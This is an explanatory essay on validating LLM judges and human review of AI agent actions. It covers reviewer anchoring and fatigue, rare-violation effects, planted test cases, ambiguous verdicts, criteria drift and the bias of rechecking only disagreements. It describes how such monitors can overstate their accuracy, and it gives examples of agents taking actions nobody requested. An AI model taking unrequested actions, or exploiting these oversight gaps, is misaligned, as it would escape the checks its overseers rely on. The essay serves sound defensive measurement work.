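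Their leniency was uneven. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested. A majority vote would therefore have labelled the call acceptable and the other six actions unacceptable. In this group, voting would have removed most of the individual mistakes and made the one common mistake permanent. (Some of the 30 may have thought the call was a good idea, which is a different matter from overlooking it.)

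A second group of 35 people first set standing rules for each kind of action, such as spending money or deleting something, and mostly chose "ask me". When the assistant then asked about the same unrequested actions, they approved 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the first group. For six of the seven actions, most people who saw the prompt approved. Yan cautions that this comparison is not a clean experiment, because people in the second group saw a prompt only if their own rule called for one. Still, a developer who collected labels from the two products could get opposite answers for five of the seven actions.

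Fatigue is harder to isolate. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' requests, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers is consistent with either habit or fatigue. Planting dangerous commands before and after a break could distinguish the two, since rest should help a tired reviewer more than one who has stopped reading out of habit.

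Reviewers may also change how they supervise rather than supervise less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users more often let agents act without asking, but also interrupted them more often. For such users, a log of approvals becomes less useful for inferring what they think, and their interruptions may be more useful.

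### When violations are rare

People also change their standard for calling something positive when positives are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to say one was present, although their ability to tell targets from other objects hardly changed. In some experiments the paper cites, the share of missed targets rose from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Small studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be somewhat exaggerated.

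The shift was stronger when people learned after each image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, which seems to lead people to expect nothing. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* describes earlier experiments in which people without feedback did the opposite, calling more things positive as true positives became scarce. This reversal is less reliable than the usual effect. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, people without feedback shifted only slightly in that direction, and chance could explain the difference.

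This matters for the random audit of actions the judge passed. About 46% of the flagged actions in the invented example are violations, but only about 1% of the passed ones are. A person who reviews the two groups separately may apply a different standard to each. Suppose reviewers recognise 95% of the violations among flagged actions but only 60% of those among passed actions, and make no other mistakes. Even if they read all 10,000 actions, they find 380 violations that the judge caught and 60 that it missed, and estimate its sensitivity at 86% instead of the true 80%. Mixing flagged and passed actions in one queue, without showing the judge's verdicts, would at least make reviewers judge them under the same conditions.

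### Label first, reveal later

The most direct remedy for anchoring is to have the reviewer record a label before seeing the judge's verdict. The software then shows the verdict and lets the reviewer reconsider. It should store both labels, because the first belongs in the evaluation set and the second may be the better guide to handling the case.

Duolingo, the language-learning company, used the first half of this procedure when labelling sentences by what they reveal about the speaker, such as age or diet. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) explain in *WhoSaidIt* that, to reduce anchoring, annotators made their own judgements before anyone considered the model's output. The researchers did not measure how much difference this made. A senior expert later reviewed some of the cases where the model and annotator disagreed, which could reintroduce anchoring if the expert knew the model's answer.

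Hiding the judge's verdict does not help if the reviewer can guess it. When a queue contains only flagged actions, the reviewer can infer that the judge called each one a violation. For the review to be blind, the queue must also include some actions the judge passed, and the judge's explanation and severity rating must be hidden along with the verdict.

Blind review is impractical for much everyday work. A programmer reading an automated comment on a code change has to see the comment, and a second reading takes time that the product was supposed to save. A developer can instead hide the verdict on a random share of cases. With 500 cases in each group, the reviewers in the invented example would agree with the judge about 85% of the time when blind and 93% when not. The 95% interval for that gap is about 3.5 to 11 percentage points, which is narrow enough to show that anchoring exists but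 too wide to measure it closely. Continuing to hide some verdicts would also show whether reviewers drift towards the judge over the months.

### Planted known cases

Blind review does not address the problem of reviewers who approve without reading. A developer can find them by planting cases with known answers among the real ones, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Reviewers should not be able to recognise a planted case, and approving one must not cause harm. It seems fair to tell reviewers that some cases are planted, although this may make them more careful than usual.

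Planted cases can also measure anchoring if some of them come with a wrong verdict from the judge. The developer compares how often reviewers correct that verdict with how often they label the same cases correctly without seeing one. In the invented example, those rates would be 45% and 90%. If every planted case carried a correct verdict, the developer couldn't detect anchoring, because a reviewer who copied the judge would get a perfect score.

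Judging one reviewer takes many planted cases. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted violations has a catch rate of 80%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 58% to 92%. Pooling reviewers gives a more precise average but hides the few who never read anything. Blatant violations also inflate everyone's catch rate, since a reviewer who always stops a command to wipe the disk may still approve an upload to the wrong folder.

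Planting known cases also changes how people review. Epping and colleagues tested this on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images were known cases, and participants learned after each one whether they had been right. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images for all 290 participants, but their share of the known cases was 20% for some participants and 50% for others. The 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms.

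That may be a good trade-off in medicine, where a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary second look, but it is riskier when measuring a judge. With 9,500 harmless actions and 500 violations, a small increase in the false-alarm rate adds more wrong positive labels than a large drop in the miss rate removes wrong negative ones. A developer who raises the share of planted violations to keep reviewers alert should therefore include enough planted harmless cases to see whether false alarms have also risen.

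Known cases can also help adjust the labels. Epping and colleagues asked some participants for a probability instead of a yes or no, and used the known cases to correct for people's tendency to give cancerous cells too low a probability. When 20% of known cases were cancerous, nine people's combined yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. The corrected probabilities missed about 9% and falsely flagged about 3% of normal cells.

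### A second model as reviewer

Developers might replace tired reviewers with a second judge model. The model can be anchored, as human reviewers can, but it would not show fatigue after 50 prompts. Anthropic's classifier, for example, blocked dangerous commands at the same rate throughout a session.

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. An earlier classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it was not shown the earlier label, and 11.3% when its prompt included the wrong label and a note that this was a repeat attempt. Kapetanovic and colleagues also inserted a wrong label at random for another 219 messages, which the earlier classifier had labelled correctly, and GPT-4.1's accuracy on these fell from 76% to 68%.

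A warning to ignore the earlier verdict worked in one test and failed in another. With the warning, the randomly inserted wrong labels no longer lowered accuracy on the 219 messages. But when GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5, a low earlier score lowered its rating by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking the model to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63 points. Newer models may be less affected by earlier verdicts, but a developer would have to test that for each model and task.

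It is easier to hide an earlier verdict from a second model than from a human reviewer, because the developer can leave it out of the prompt and doesn't have to trust the model not to look. The developer still has to check the rest of the prompt for traces of the first review, such as a field containing "second review" or a folder named after the first verdict.

Even a blind second model may repeat the first one's mistakes. In Schroeder and colleagues' data, Llama's labels had an F1 of 0.62 against GPT-4's but only 0.44 against those of unaided people. We can't tell from the models' agreement whether they shared errors or both read the quotes better than the people did. A second model is useful for finding cases a person should check, but its agreement with the first is weak evidence that either is right.

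## Cases with more than one defensible verdict

Unlike the cases discussed so far, some cases have two defensible verdicts because the criteria leave room for both. When two careful reviewers disagree about such a case, neither has made an error, but a test set that stores only one of their verdicts will penalise any judge that gives the other.

### One folder, two reasonable verdicts

Suppose reviewers are applying a rule that an agent must not delete files without the user's permission. A user asks the agent to "tidy up the folder", and it deletes three old drafts of a report and keeps the final version. One reviewer could call this a violation because the user didn't mention deleting anything, while another could call it harmless because clearing out old drafts is a normal part of tidying up. This case is indeterminate, meaning that more than one verdict is defensible under the stated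 criteria.

In the folder case, the reviewers know exactly what the agent did but disagree about what the request allowed, so more careful review does not settle it. This makes the case indeterminate rather than hard. It may be hard to work out whether a long script deletes a database, but a reviewer who reads the code carefully enough will find the answer.

Suppose that, of 100 careful reviewers, 20 think "violation" is the only reasonable verdict, 20 think the same of "no violation", and 60 consider both reasonable, but the software makes everyone pick one. If a quarter of the 60 pick "violation", the vote is 35 to 65 and the majority label is "no violation". If three quarters pick it, the vote is 65 to 35 and the majority label is "violation", although nobody's view of the case has changed.

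Asking reviewers only to accept or reject a judge's verdict loses even more information. If 60 of 100 reviewers would accept either "violation" or "no violation" and the rest are evenly split, 80 will accept whichever verdict the judge gave. The resulting label matches that verdict and appears strongly supported, so a later judge that reaches the opposite verdict is marked wrong.

### Asking for every reasonable verdict

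*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual method forced choice and proposes asking each reviewer for a response set instead, meaning every verdict the reviewer considers reasonable. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, or both. In the folder case, 80 reviewers would include "violation" and 80 would include "no violation", so the result would not look like a clear verdict either way.

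An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, separates three reasons why people rate the same item differently. They may interpret the task differently, they may have a lapse of attention, or they may consider several answers reasonable and differ in which one they pick. The model is

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ is the share of people who would give each response set if they answered carefully, E describes how lapses change those answers, and F describes how people pick one verdict from their set. O is the resulting share of people who choose each verdict, and a forced-choice log contains only this information.

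For the folder case, θ is 20% "violation" only, 20% "no violation" only and 60% both. Without lapses, and with a quarter of the undecided picking "violation", O is 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 35% for "violation". If one reviewer in ten lapses and gives one of the other two response sets at random, the shares become 22%, 22% and 56%, and the vote for "violation" becomes 0.22 + 0.25 × 0.56 = 36%. These lapses shift the vote by one point, compared with the 30-point shift from a different habit among the undecided.

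The vote alone isn't enough to infer the reviewers' opinions. A vote of 35 to 65 could come from the reviewers above, or from 35 people who are sure the agent broke the rule and 65 who are sure it didn't. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without lapses, forced choices reveal the response sets only if the answer options cover every possible set. For a yes-or-no question, adding a third option for "both are reasonable" is enough.

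### Why the judge that agrees best can be the worse one

Suppose 400 of the 9,500 actions labeled harmless in the invented example are like the folder case, with the same split of opinion, and got that label only because reviewers had to pick one verdict and most picked harmless. The company uses the judge to pause risky actions and ask the user first. It wants a pause whenever at least half of reviewers would consider "violation" reasonable, which is true of all 400.

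Judges A and B give identical verdicts except on 400 actions that the company wanted to pause. A lets them all through and B pauses them all. Yet A's accuracy against the majority labels is four percentage points higher, because A resolves doubt the way most undecided reviewers do, by letting the action through.

A company that wanted a pause only when most reviewers would choose "violation" outright would be right to prefer A. The company has to set this policy itself, because it can't be derived from the labels. Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters with 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Judges selected by standard forced-choice validation performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In an example on the GitHub page for the study's software, the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, ranks fourth under the forced-choice method.

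The 31% is the largest gap, not a typical one, and such figures can depend a lot on assumptions. The earlier version reported a 34% gap for five models that rated the toxicity of online comments. The comments came from Civil Comments, a public dataset that contained only forced choices and did not separate "not toxic" from "hard to say". Guerdan and colleagues therefore had to assume how many of the people who gave either answer would also have accepted "toxic" as reasonable.

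Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the majority labels. It was also the best of the five judges at deciding which comments to remove when the assumed share was 20% or less. At 30%, its decisions matched the human ones on 55% of comments, about a third lower than the best judge's 84%. Mistral Small matched the human decisions on 6% of comments when the assumed share was zero and on all of them when it was 40%. If its own verdicts stayed the same, raising the assumed share from zero to 40% reversed the human decision on about 94% of comments.

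The toxicity result is good evidence that forced choices can hide which judge is better, but weak evidence of how often this happens. A developer can find out by collecting both a forced choice and a response set on the same cases. The software page suggests that about 100 such cases are enough to estimate the missing response sets for the remaining cases reasonably well.

In the earlier version's simulations, lapses affected the choice of judge less than forced-choice effects did, even when 30% of ratings contained a lapse. Lapses occur only in the human ratings and tend to lower every judge's score, but when forced to choose, people and judges can resolve doubt in opposite directions, which favours some judges over others. The number of reviewers mattered more than either. Going from one rating per item to three helped most, and one rating with a complete set of options worked as well as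 three ratings without one.

### Standards that form during review

Reviewers often work out their standards by looking at examples, rather than knowing them before they start, as the folder case assumes. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching nine experienced practitioners grade a model's outputs. The model's task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets.

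Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted existing ones. Two of them at first failed any output that contained an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not consider bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Those grades would look reliable in a consistency check, but they did not reflect the participant's opinion.

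The study was small and the sessions were short, so the participants might have settled on fixed criteria with more time. Shankar and colleagues doubt this, because the criteria changed in response to the outputs, and a new model or prompt produces new kinds of output. They compare this to teachers revising their marking scheme as they discover what mistakes students make. The old grades stay in a log of reviewer decisions unless somebody goes back and regrades the earlier outputs, as a teacher can with earlier papers.

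Suppose reviewers treat deletions like the one in the folder case as violations for three months and then start accepting them. If 150 of the 400 cases date from before the change, those are labeled "violation" and the other 250 "no violation". A judge that treats all 400 alike will disagree with either 150 or 250 of the labels. To match every label, it would have to copy the change in the reviewers' standards, which it can't do without knowing the date of each case.

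To detect drift, a developer can mix old cases into the current queue without showing the earlier label. If a reviewer regrades 100 cases and changes 15 labels, about equally in both directions, the changes look like random error. If 13 of the 15 go from "violation" to "no violation", the reviewer's standard has probably changed, since chance would produce a split that lopsided less than 1% of the time. The remedy is to write down the new standard and regrade the affected cases. Having reviewers read some outputs before any label counts also helps. One of Shankar's participants, who had skipped this step, suggested reading at least 20.

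### How much experts disagree

A judge model's agreement with people means little unless we know how well people agree with each other. In OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of chatbots on health questions, physicians decided whether replies met specific criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians and found disagreement on 22.5% of 29,511 cases.

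HealthBench reports agreement as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 as a judge, while physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the theme. The judge therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but a developer who saw only the 0.71 might conclude that the judge was poor.

Newer tests give similar results. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test, compared its judge with two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions per group. The judge's macro F1 was 0.84 against one group and 0.81 against the other, so the choice of physicians could change a judge's score by three points.

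A judge can agree with human reviewers more often than they agree with each other, although researchers often call agreement between humans a ceiling. Suppose every case has a correct verdict and two physicians are each right 87% of the time, independently of each other. They would agree with each other on about 77% of cases, roughly as in HealthBench, but a perfect judge would agree with each of them on 87%. A score above the human level is therefore not suspicious in itself. A judge that reaches the human level may still be worse than a physician, because it may err on cases that every physician gets right.

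These figures also do not show how much of the disagreement is legitimate. Differences between individual physicians, such as how strict or lenient they are, explain only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench's labels, and removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowers the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Most of the variation is specific to particular combinations of physician and case, which could reflect either considered differences of opinion or lapses.

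Separating reviewer error from indeterminate cases requires asking the same physician about the same case twice, which HealthBench did not do. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reread biopsies they had earlier classed as atypical, a borderline category, and repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are that inconsistent about chatbot replies, a good part of the 22.5% is error. A reviewer giving the same answer weeks apart, with a reason, is better evidence that a case is indeterminate than a single disagreement between two people.

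### Indeterminate or just badly specified

A case can seem to have more than one defensible verdict only because the rule is vague. The folder case would have only one if the rule said that "tidy" allows an agent to move files but not delete them. A developer who accepts both verdicts may never clarify the rule, and the agent's users will then get inconsistent protection.

HealthBench gives this objection some support. A separate group of physicians had marked which conversations contained uncertainty and whether more information could resolve it:

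| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| None | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Some that more information could resolve | 28.0% |

Missing context and unclear wording roughly doubled disagreement among physicians, while real medical uncertainty made no difference. Perhaps physicians can agree that a good reply should admit the uncertainty, even when they don't know the medical answer. Developers should therefore look for missing information and loose wording before accepting a disagreement as legitimate.

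Better wording will not remove most of the disagreement. Physicians still disagreed on 13% of the cases not marked as uncertain, and the uncertainty categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. According to the software page for Guerdan's study, clearer definitions help, but properties such as helpfulness will always leave some room for interpretation.

A developer could also misuse the label "either" to inflate a judge's accuracy. The invented judge's accuracy is 94.25%, but it would rise to 99% if its developer labelled all 475 false alarms "either". Reviewers should apply the label before they know the judge's verdict, and state the two readings of the rule that lead to the two verdicts. Reviewers who cannot state both readings may just be unsure, and should have a separate answer such as "can't tell".

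### What to do with the cases that remain

Suppose the 400 indeterminate actions in the invented example survive every attempt to clarify the rule, and the judge flags 240 of them. Its verdicts stay the same in every row below:

| How the 400 cases count | Sensitivity | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As harmless, following the majority | 80% | 46% | 94.25% |
| Not at all | 80% | 63% | 96.51% |
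| Either verdict is correct | 86% | 73% | 96.65% |
| As violations, following the company's pause policy | 71% | 73% | 95.05% |

(In the third row, a flag counts as a correctly caught violation and a pass as a correctly passed harmless action.)

If the developer drops these cases, every remaining error is a real one. This makes sense for checking whether a judge can handle the basics. But users will still bring such cases, and the score no longer covers them. The cases are also hard to find. If two reviewers label each of the 400 by forced choice and the developer drops those on which they disagree, about 218 will stay in the set, because two reviewers who find either verdict defensible often pick the same one. The developer will also lose clear cases on which one reviewer made a mistake.

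Keeping the whole distribution of labels preserves more information. Borgohain and Mariathas favour this because it can distinguish a judge that is plainly wrong from one whose verdict matches a minority of experts. But it requires several reviewers for each case. In HealthBench, 94% of cases have exactly two, so for those cases the recorded share of reviewers giving any label can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

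Scoring judge models against the distribution of reviewers' forced choices can still mislead. Suppose judge A gives the folder case a 30% probability of being a violation and judge B gives it 75%. Measured against the 35% of reviewers who picked "violation", A's squared error is 0.0025 and B's is 0.16. Measured against the 80% who considered "violation" reasonable, A's is 0.25 and B's is 0.0025, so B now scores better than A.

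Allowing "either" as an answer fixes this and works even with one reviewer per case. It may also take less effort for yes-or-no questions, since reviewers don't have to break ties, although Guerdan's software page says that this needs more research. The risk is that reviewers use it to avoid thinking. Also, if both verdicts count as correct, a judge can flag one deletion, pass an identical one and be scored correct on both. It is better to score the clear cases on their own and report separately how often the judge flags the indeterminate ones and whether it treats similar ones alike.

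The remaining option is to give one expert the final decision. hamel.dev argues that this keeps the standard consistent, and that having to choose pass or fail forces the expert to work out what matters. In one of its examples, an assistant that cancels a flight as soon as the user asks gets a pass, with a written note that it should have asked for confirmation first. Another expert could reasonably fail it for that reason. A test set that stores only "pass" loses the doubt recorded in the note.

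The choice of expert can matter a lot. In *JHealthBench-L*, replacing one physician with the other would change about a quarter of the labels. A single expert also makes mistakes that nobody else catches, and may leave the company. Relying on one expert is still probably the best place to start for a small team with one product, because somebody has to decide what the product should do when both verdicts are reasonable. The expert can make that decision once, as a written policy such as "pause if in doubt", while other reviewers keep marking which cases are in doubt. If the policy changes, the developer can recompute the labels without having the cases reviewed again.

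## Rechecking only the disagreements

Expert time is expensive, so developers often ask an expert to settle only the cases on which the judge and the reviewer disagree. They then correct the labels and recompute the judge's score. Medical researchers call this discrepant resolution, or discrepant analysis. It usually improves the labels, but it also tends to make the score too high, because nobody rechecks the cases on which the judge and the reviewer made the same mistake.

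### The argument for it

The reasoning behind the practice goes roughly like this:

1. Expert time is scarce and should go where it will find the most wrong labels.
2. Wrong labels are much more common where the judge and the reviewer disagree.
3. The expert is more reliable than either of them.
4. Where the judge and the reviewer agree, the label is correct.
5. So once the expert has settled the disagreements, the labels are correct and the score is accurate.

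In the invented example, the blind reviewers who are right 90% of the time mislabel 1,000 of the 10,000 actions. About 940 of those mistakes are among the 1,460 actions on which they disagree with the judge, so an expert who reads only those 1,460, about 15% of the total, can correct about 94% of the wrong labels.

Rechecking only the disagreements wrongly assumes that agreed labels are correct. A judge and a reviewer can make the same mistake by coincidence, because the case is hard for both, or because the reviewer followed the judge. Even a few such mistakes matter, because each one is scored as a correct decision by the judge.

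### What a perfect expert leaves behind

The table shows how many of the 10,000 actions the expert never sees because the reviewer agreed with the judge. The anchored reviewers are the ones who see the judge's verdict and give way in half of their disagreements with it. (The numbers are averages, rounded.)

| Judge's verdict | Truth | Actions | Blind reviewers agree | Anchored reviewers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
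| Flags | Violation | 400 | 360 | 380 |
| Flags | Harmless | 475 | 48 | 261 |
| Passes | Violation | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Passes | Harmless | 9,025 | 8,122 | 8,574 |

Blind reviewers repeat about 58 of the judge's 575 mistakes and anchored reviewers about 316. Those labels stay wrong, and the judge gets credit for matching them. If the expert never errs, the judge's scores before and after the recheck are:

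| | Truth | Blind, before | Blind, after | Anchored, before | Anchored, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 29% | 83.3% | 56% | 93.6% |
| Specificity | 95% | 94.6% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| Precision | 46% | 47% | 51% | 73% | 76% |
| Accuracy | 94.25% | 85.4% | 94.8% | 92.7% | 97.4% |

With blind reviewers, the recheck helps a great deal, leaving measured sensitivity only three points too high. It moves measured sensitivity from 24 points too low to 14 points too high when reviewers are anchored.

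With a perfect expert, the measured error rate is the judge's true error rate multiplied by the share of its mistakes that the reviewers caught. Blind reviewers catch 90% of the judge's mistakes, so a true error rate of 5.75% is measured as 5.2%. Anchored reviewers catch 45%, so the same rate is measured as 2.6%. If reviewers accepted every verdict, the expert would have no disagreements to recheck, and the judge would score 100%.

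A developer who sees only the results would probably trust the anchored set more, because it has half as many disagreements to settle and the judge does better on it by every measure.

The corrected labels can also make a better judge look worse than the old one. After the recheck, a perfect new judge would score 96.8% accuracy on the anchored set, below the old judge's 97.4%, and its sensitivity would appear to be 63%. The expert could fix this by also rechecking the new judge's disagreements with the labels, but this would still miss any mistakes that a real new judge shares with the old labels.

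The recheck may change nothing in a log of accepts and rejects. The reviewers who approve half of all cases unread make the judge's precision appear to be 73% instead of 46%. They reject a flag only after reading the case properly, so an expert who rechecks their rejects will confirm every one. The measured precision stays at 73%, although the developer can now report that an expert has verified the disagreements.

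### The dispute over chlamydia tests

Medical researchers argued about this in the 1990s, when laboratories were evaluating new tests that detect the bacterium *Chlamydia trachomatis* by copying its DNA. The established method, growing the bacterium in a cell culture, misses some infections, so when a DNA test was positive and the culture was negative, the DNA test could well be right. Researchers ran further tests on those specimens, counted the confirmed ones as infected, and recalculated the DNA test's accuracy.

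Hadgu (1996) objected in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* that the resulting sensitivity and specificity are too high, even if a perfect test settles the discrepancies. DNA tests can react to contamination or dead bacteria, and clinics that screen the general population would underestimate these false alarms if they relied on an inflated specificity.

Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of Bias in Diagnostic-Test Sensitivity and Specificity Estimates*, defended discrepant analysis by comparing it with the realistic alternative, treating culture as the truth. They found that discrepant analysis biases specificity only slightly, and generally less than relying on culture alone does. They were more cautious about sensitivity, where the result depends critically on whether culture ever gives a false positive.

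Both findings can be reproduced with the invented judge, with reviewers in place of culture. The reviewers overlook 20% of violations, never call a harmless action a violation, and err independently of the judge. As in the chlamydia studies, the expert rechecks only the actions that the judge flagged and the reviewers considered harmless. After the recheck, the judge's measured specificity rises from 94.2% to 95.0%, which is correct, and its measured sensitivity is 83%, slightly above the true 80%. But if the reviewers also mislabel just 1% of harmless actions, measured sensitivity falls to 70%, because about 90 harmless actions now count as violations that the judge missed, and the expert doesn't recheck them.

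*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) reached a similar overall verdict, finding that the bias usually favours the new test. The size of the bias depends on the share of abnormal specimens, particularly for sensitivity and precision when abnormal specimens are scarce, as violations are in most judge evaluations.

In *Discrepant analysis* (1999), Hadgu replied to the defence, disputing that the bias in specificity is small and arguing that the method breaks a basic principle because the new test's result helps determine who counts as infected. The principle seems right for designing studies. It does not refute the narrower point that Green and colleagues made, since a flawed correction can still bring an estimate closer to the truth than no correction, although a researcher usually can't tell whether it has.

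### The FDA's example

The FDA agreed with Hadgu in a March 2003 draft guidance. It told test makers not to present a table revised by discrepant resolution, or any sensitivity or specificity calculated from such a table, and called the method ["just a more complicated wrong solution"](#) to the problem of an imperfect reference.

 The FDA illustrated this with 220 patients who each took a new test and an older one. The two tests disagreed on nine patients, and the best available method then settled those nine:

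| New test | Older test | Patients | Have the condition | Count as having it after the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 40 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | | 220 | 51 | 46 |

The recheck raises agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%. The new test actually detects 44 of the 51 patients with the condition, a sensitivity of 86%. Before the recheck, it matches 40 of the older test's 44 positives, or 91%. Afterwards, it appears to detect 45 of 46, or 98%. Here the recheck moves the estimated sensitivity further from the true value, mainly because both tests missed the same six patients.

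Rechecking only the disagreements can't lower the agreement rate, whoever does it, because disagreements can become agreements but agreed cases are never rechecked. The FDA points out that even deciding the disagreements by coin flip would raise the rate. In the invented example, settling the blind reviewers' 1,460 disagreements this way would raise the judge's apparent accuracy from 85.4% to 92.7%.

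The final version, from March 2007, keeps the draft's example and position. It replaces "perfect standard" with "reference standard", meaning the best available method. It also says that the estimate is unbiased only if the recheck uses a reference standard and includes at least some of the cases on which the tests agree. The guidance is not legally binding.

Researchers still recheck only the disagreements. In *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting* (2021), a chlamydia study in Fiji, the laboratory ran a third test only when the first two disagreed. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test* (2022) reports a sensitivity of 100% for chlamydia in urine after DNA sequencing settled the discrepancies between two tests, so the figure does not account for any infections that both tests missed.

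### What the disagreements can show

Rechecking only the disagreements does correctly show whether the judge or the reviewers are more accurate. When they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases don't affect the gap in accuracy. Of the 1,460 disagreements with blind reviewers, the judge is right in 942.5 and the reviewers in 517.5. The difference is 425 actions, or 4.25 percentage points, which is the gap between the judge's 94.25% accuracy and the reviewers' 90%.

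The same shortcut works for comparing two judges. If an expert labels only the actions where the judges disagree, the developer can calculate the exact difference in their accuracy on the full evaluation set, but not how accurate either one is. The developer can't calculate the difference in sensitivity this way, because that requires knowing the total number of violations in the set.

### Language models that flag suspect labels

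Benchmark builders now use language models to decide which labels an expert should recheck. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it repeats the problem of rechecking only the disagreements if the builders then use the corrected benchmark to evaluate similar models.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used language models to look for wrong labels in existing datasets and found that 6% to 21% of labels were wrong. When the models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, they were right over two thirds of the time. The paper reports that models may perform up to 15% better than they appeared to when scored against the original labels. Many of the models' apparent errors were surely the annotators' mistakes. But checking only the labels that models reject misses the mistakes that models share with annotators, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated.

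*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* used more careful human review. The task is to choose which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. A panel of models picked out suspicious items, three lexicographers reviewed each one independently, and agreement between two of them settled the label. This changed 211 labels and removed 56 items that had no answer. The leading models score about ten points higher on the corrected labels than on the original ones, although part of that gain comes from an earlier correction by other researchers. The lexicographers reviewed only the items that the panel had picked out, so any wrong label that the models accepted would have stayed. According to the paper, Alt and colleagues did include a control sample in 2020, when they used disagreement between models to correct TACRED, another language benchmark.

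Two audits that also covered agreed cases show how much leaving those cases out can matter. *Hard or Mislabeled?* rescored models on part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that an earlier model had failed to classify, using labels people made from scratch. Changing the best model's score only where a wrong label had caused an error raised its accuracy by 8.0 points. Also correcting the labels it had matched reduced the gain to 1.0 point (95% interval −0.2 to 2.2), because 13% of the answers originally scored as correct were wrong.

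*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, the audit of scanned document pages, changed the labels of 1,166 test pages. LayoutLMv3, a model trained on the collection's original labels, had predicted the old, wrong label for 75.8% of these pages, so an expert who rechecked only its disagreements would have seen about a quarter of them. After the full correction, the two models that had led on the original labels both scored lower, because they had learned some of the collection's mistakes. A judge trained on past reviewer decisions could likewise gain an unearned advantage by learning the reviewers' mistakes.

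### Rechecking some of the agreements too

The fix is to have the expert also label a random sample of the agreed cases, and to weight each sampled case by the number of cases it represents. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999) worked out the estimates and their standard errors in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*. The method does not assume that the judge and the reviewers err independently.

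Their invented example has 3,000 specimens. A perfect test checks 200 from each of the four combinations of results:

| New test | Reference test | Specimens | Share truly positive | Estimated positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 1,800 | 95% | 1,710 |
| Positive | Negative | 600 | 40% | 240 |
| Negative | Positive | 200 | 15% | 30 |
| Negative | Negative | 400 | 15% | 60 |

The new test detects an estimated 1,950 of 2,040 positives, so its sensitivity is 95.6%, give or take 1.4 points. Comparing it with the reference test alone would give 90%, and resolving only the disagreements would give 98.6%. Both are wrong, but the second is closer to the truth. In the FDA's example, the reference test alone comes closer. Hawkins and colleagues stress that neither method is always less biased. Their design needs 800 perfect tests, while checking specimens without using the first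 two results would take about 1,450 for the same precision.

For the invented judge and the anchored reviewers, the expert could label all 730 disagreements, 200 of the 641 actions that both called violations, and 800 of the 8,629 that both called harmless. On average, the expert would find about 81 harmless actions in the sample of 200 and 5 violations in the sample of 800. Scaled up to the full groups, the expert's labels give about 400 violations that the judge caught and 100 that it missed, for a sensitivity of 80%. The estimate is accurate to within roughly seven percentage points.

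This takes 1,730 expert reviews, only slightly fewer than the roughly 1,800 that a plain random sample would need for the same precision. Blind reviewers save much more work. With the same sample sizes, the expert would label 2,460 actions to get within roughly three points, while a plain random sample would need about 5,700 for the same precision. The anchored reviewers' labels save so little work because they repeat so many of the judge's mistakes.

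Mixing agreed cases into the expert's queue also keeps an expert who sees the reviewer's label from working out the judge's verdict.

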